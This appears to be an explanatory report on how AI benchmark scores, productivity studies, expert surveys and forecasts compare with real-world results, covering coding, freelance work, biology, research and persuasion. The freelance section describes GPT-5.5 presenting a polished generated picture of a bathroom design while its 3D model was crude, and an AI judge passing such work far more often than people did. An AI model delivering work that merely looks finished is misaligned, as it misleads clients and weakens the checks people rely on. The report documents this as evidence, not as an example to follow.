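In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's programmers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active programmer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

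AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to allow for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. A programmer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and continued to rise with use. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

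The study's main weakness is that the programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. If the most productive programmers also use AI most, the study will overstate AI's effect on productivity.

There is good evidence that the programmers weren't simply gaming the public target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each person started using AI, not when the boss announced the goal. But this doesn't show that the extra code was worth writing.

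The gain was about 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. That fits METR's finding that AI slowed experts down on mature projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.

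Checking all this code became a problem. The company's programmers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers made up much of the difference. The company did not undo a larger share of changes, but some faults take longer to appear than the study lasted.

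AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author, after adjusting for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds when reviewing AI-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds, perhaps because so many approvals had become a formality.

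### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared those who started using AI with similarly active programmers from the same week a year earlier. The study covers three generations of tools between 2022 and 2026: code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Programmers who had adopted all three increased their output by these multiples:

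| Measure | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The nearer a measure is to a finished product, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks: AI writes the code, but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when to release it. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has only two inputs:

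output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the amount of code written and *H* is the human work that follows. Both start at 1, so output does too. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. The equal weights are invented. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even if AI could write unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 per cent.

A small rise in releases could therefore occur whether AI's ability to write code is modest or enormous. The 17-fold rise in lines of code is no better as a measure of that ability, because AI often writes more code than a job needs. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour they had expected a job to take, and still finished later.

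Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't show which.

The study's main weakness is that programmers weren't randomly assigned to use the tools. They may start using AI just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. Matching programmers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks reduces this problem but can't remove it.

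### Freelance jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on whole jobs. It uses 240 projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs, that professionals had completed, mostly for clients on the freelance website Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A model receives the client's brief and files, and passes if people judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

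In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent. The 2.5 per cent figure is a year out of date as the limit of what AI can do.

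The early rise came from a more generous test setup as well as better models. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists an original budget of $30 a project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the models had $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised each draft like a demanding client. The later scores are fair because a customer can use the same setup.

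The score can also understate how useful a model is. A video that needs ten more minutes of editing may fail just like an empty file, although a professional would be glad to start from the video. On the other hand, the test leaves out jobs that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score on tasks like the ones in this test would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

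On these projects, models did no worse on jobs that took people longer. The time a job takes people, which METR's time horizon uses to predict what models can do in software, would therefore also be a poor guide to which of these jobs a model can do. A model may finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

Grading the work is difficult too. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the 3D file to find out. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human pass rate on earlier models, but the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. A company that uses AI to check AI's work may also accept work that people would reject.

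### Biology, research and persuasion

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models. One long-form virology test showed no clear benefit.

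*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. The two groups had about equally little laboratory experience. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

About four people succeeded with models and about five without, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if models had doubled the success rate to ten people out of 77, chance could have explained the difference. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all. It provides no evidence about the models of late 2026, which nobody has yet tested in this way.

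In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions.

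Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. Newer models have come out since. Still, the result shows why success on open mathematical problems, where a program can check the proof, doesn't carry over to all research. Researchers in most fields have to decide which experiment would answer the question and whether a result means what it seems to.

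AI did much better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, even when the experts could prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

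Much of the AI's advantage apparently came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The experiments' main weakness is that every conversation took place in text, which suits a language model much better than someone used to talking to people in person. They show that the AI had an advantage in online chat, but don't establish that it would have one face to face.

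### Why a good score may save no time

Some of the gap between tests and work comes from reliability. Suppose a job takes *h* minutes by hand, and giving it to a model takes *c* minutes of someone's time for writing the instructions and checking the result. The model succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the job by hand. On average, the person spends:

time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

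AI saves time on average only if *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *h*, where *p* is the model's success rate, *c* is the time a person spends instructing it and checking its work, and *h* is the time the job takes without AI. This assumes that the person redoes the whole job when the model fails. If an hour-long job needs 20 minutes of instructing and checking, a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time cuts the average to 26 minutes. If the job needs 50 minutes of instructing and checking, the same model cuts the average only to 56 minutes. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 62 minutes, which is slower than not using AI. Benchmarks measure something like *p* but not *c*, because the testers do the checking.

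The same formula shows that an unreliable model can still save time. If a freelance job takes 11.5 hours and a client can instruct the model and check its work in one hour, a 41 per cent success rate cuts the average time to under eight hours, ignoring the cost of running the model. But this works only if the client can recognise bad work. A client who accepts the fake bathroom picture may not discover the mistake until the builders arrive, and the formula leaves out the cost of faults that nobody catches.

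Unstated context lowers *p* at work. METR found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change correctly but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only ran the program might have passed that work, but the project's maintainers would have sent it back. An experienced colleague already knows such rules, and a new one can ask. Better instructions would help the model, but writing them takes time, which raises *c*.

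Even when AI saves time on a task, the organisation may not produce more. If a programmer finishes a change in half the time but it then waits a week for a reviewer, customers will hardly notice. Hiring more reviewers might help customers more than buying a better model would.

Few of these obstacles applied to the fundraising experiment. The AI only had to hold a conversation, nobody had to approve each message before it was sent, and a failed attempt lost only a possible donation. A charity using such a system with the public would risk more, because it would be responsible for any false claims the AI made in its name.

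## Expert surveys and the record of predictions

Few people have time to compare trials, audits and benchmark scores themselves, so many rely on what experts think of AI or on whoever seems to have predicted its progress best so far.

### What researchers think of the hype

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report. Of these, 67 per cent were mainly academic and 19 per cent worked in corporate research; about a fifth of all respondents were students (AAAI, 2025). The results that critics like to quote are in the report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Of those who answered the chapter's questions, 79 per cent disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 74 per cent said that hype drives the direction of research.

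Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 36 per cent chose this one. If that is a share of all 475 respondents, about 170 people answered and about 135 of them disagreed. The share of the whole group who disagree could then be anywhere from 28 per cent, if everyone who skipped the question would have agreed, to 92 per cent, if they would all have disagreed. People who are annoyed by hype were probably keener to answer questions about it, and Brooks warns readers about this bias.

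The first question also didn't specify whether people overestimate or underestimate AI, or whose perception it meant. Brooks is probably right to take the answers to mean that respondents found the perception overblown, since later questions asked about ways to counter the hype. The question about research asked how "the mismatch" was hindering it, which assumed that there was a mismatch.

The survey is good evidence that many researchers resented the hype and thought it was distorting their field. They are well placed to judge the distortion because they see which projects get money. The survey is weak evidence about what any particular model can do, because nobody asked the researchers to check a specific claim and they answered before most of the systems now in use existed.

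TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76 per cent of respondents to the same survey thought that adding computing power and data to current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone can believe that and still think that today's models are very capable, or that a different approach will soon succeed.

### Forecasts that were too low

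The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts for numerical predictions. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score that any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

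The problem set changes over time, though, and a reader noted under the post that this version had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The experts' prediction of the top score was still wrong, but a few lucky answers could account for part of the error.

Other forecasts erred in the same direction. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the Riemann proof holds up, that took about a year. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*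 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that METR put Mythos at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

An earlier tournament, in 2022, asked for probabilities. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier penalty:

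penalty = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The superforecasters' penalty is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, while someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would get 0.25. One bad score doesn't show that a group forecasts badly, because unlikely things do happen, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models went on to reach on three other benchmarks. The four errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four questions wrong.

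The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Their accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on the risks AI poses by 2100. A good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore little reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts.

The results of forecasting surveys also depend on wording. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that one question gave panellists three scenarios for 2030, and that even the slowest described something close to AGI. The question also asked what share of panellists would eventually pick each scenario. Expecting 20 per cent of them to pick the fastest scenario is not the same as giving it a 20 per cent chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute revised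 its report after critics identified an error in how it had handled this question, according to a note under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Predictions with a date

People on both sides of the argument like to collect the other side's failed predictions. A fair comparison counts a prediction from either side only if it gives a deadline and an outcome that others can check. This excludes "AI will eventually replace doctors", which can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline, and "AI will never write a good novel", which could be proved wrong but never right.

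Optimists have often been wrong about AI, and Dostert's forecast for machine translation is an early example. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which was off by about three decades. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a prediction that failed completely.

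Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Programs now match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting certain abnormalities in a scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing.

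Sceptics' failed predictions often concern a particular task. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model was. Within about a year, text-only models were answering such questions correctly. His example may have been in their training data by then, but they could also answer versions of the question with different objects.

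ChatGPT got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exam in January 2023, and Caplan bet money that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A in March 2023.

Hofstadter and LeCun gave no dates, so strictly speaking their predictions don't meet the rule. But they said something could not happen, and a single success refutes that claim, though not their wider views. LeCun may still be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, just as Simon's failed prediction doesn't show that machines will never do all human work.

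Some people grade their own predictions. Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on developments that surprised him and that he had missed.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, AI companies automate their own programming and then their research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened, and concludes that progress on them was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

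Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion, as predicted, but in October 2025 instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the graders put it at 74.5 per cent. OpenAI later found so many of the benchmark's tasks faulty that an honest score of 85 per cent was probably impossible.

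*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, is more favourable and puts the same model's SWE-bench score at 80 per cent. The higher figure probably comes from a setup that makes several attempts and keeps the best one.

In August 2026 the group graded itself again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality is moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and uses 75 per cent as a working figure. The increase from 65 per cent in the first grading doesn't show that progress sped up, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the missed ones about benchmarks in mid-2025. The method of averaging matters as much, since the 65 per cent was an average over categories, and a simple mean of the individual predictions in that grading gave 75 per cent.

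A scenario can also get events wrong even when its numbers are roughly right. This one has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group admits that nothing like this seems to have happened. Its most dramatic claims are about 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

### Higher scores and later dates

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

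| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group predicted benchmark results fairly well, so not all forecasters underestimate them. It overestimated public concern about technology and underestimated how much customers would spend.

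On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031 in December 2024. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, so the expected wait was still about six years, even though scores on FrontierMath and other benchmarks had risen enormously. The question requires more than test scores, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so progress in mathematics might not bring the date much closer. In 2020 the median had been decades further off, so whether forecasters have become more or less optimistic depends on the starting date.

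Forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on tests while investors overestimate what it can do in practice. Suppose experts expect a model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems, and it solves 33 per cent. An investor who concludes from this that software companies can dismiss a third of their programmers would still be expecting too much of the model.

In METR's first trial, experts expected AI to save programmers a lot of time, but it slowed them down. Brooks describes how social scientists studied ways to help truck drivers expected to lose their jobs to self-driving trucks, but the trucks did not arrive on time. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later.

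The revenue figures are the best evidence against Patel's view, although revenue measures what customers pay, not how much they benefit. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected a model to manage eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 2037. So if people overestimate AI's practical effects, the evidence points to investors, executives and commentators more than to the general public.

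### Choosing which predictions to count

If optimists and sceptics each made a hundred predictions and got half of them right, either side could list fifty of the other's failures. Listing only the failures is cherry-picking, and it is as uninformative as showing one good answer out of twenty. Someone who quotes Hinton on radiologists should also mention the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal.

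The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting every prediction helps, but a rate of 48 per cent full hits means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, since anyone could score highly by predicting only that next year's models will be better.

Graders can also disagree about the same predictions. "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *How did Leopold do* (2026) calls revenue his clearest miss, because he predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion, though his deadline was still months away. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says his clearest miss was predicting that open-source models would fade. It also states what evidence would change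 each of its verdicts.

A bigger test is Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposes a more precise version of the prediction and gives it around a 6 per cent chance of coming true. The Brier penalty for that estimate will be 0.88 if the prediction comes true and 0.004 if it doesn't.
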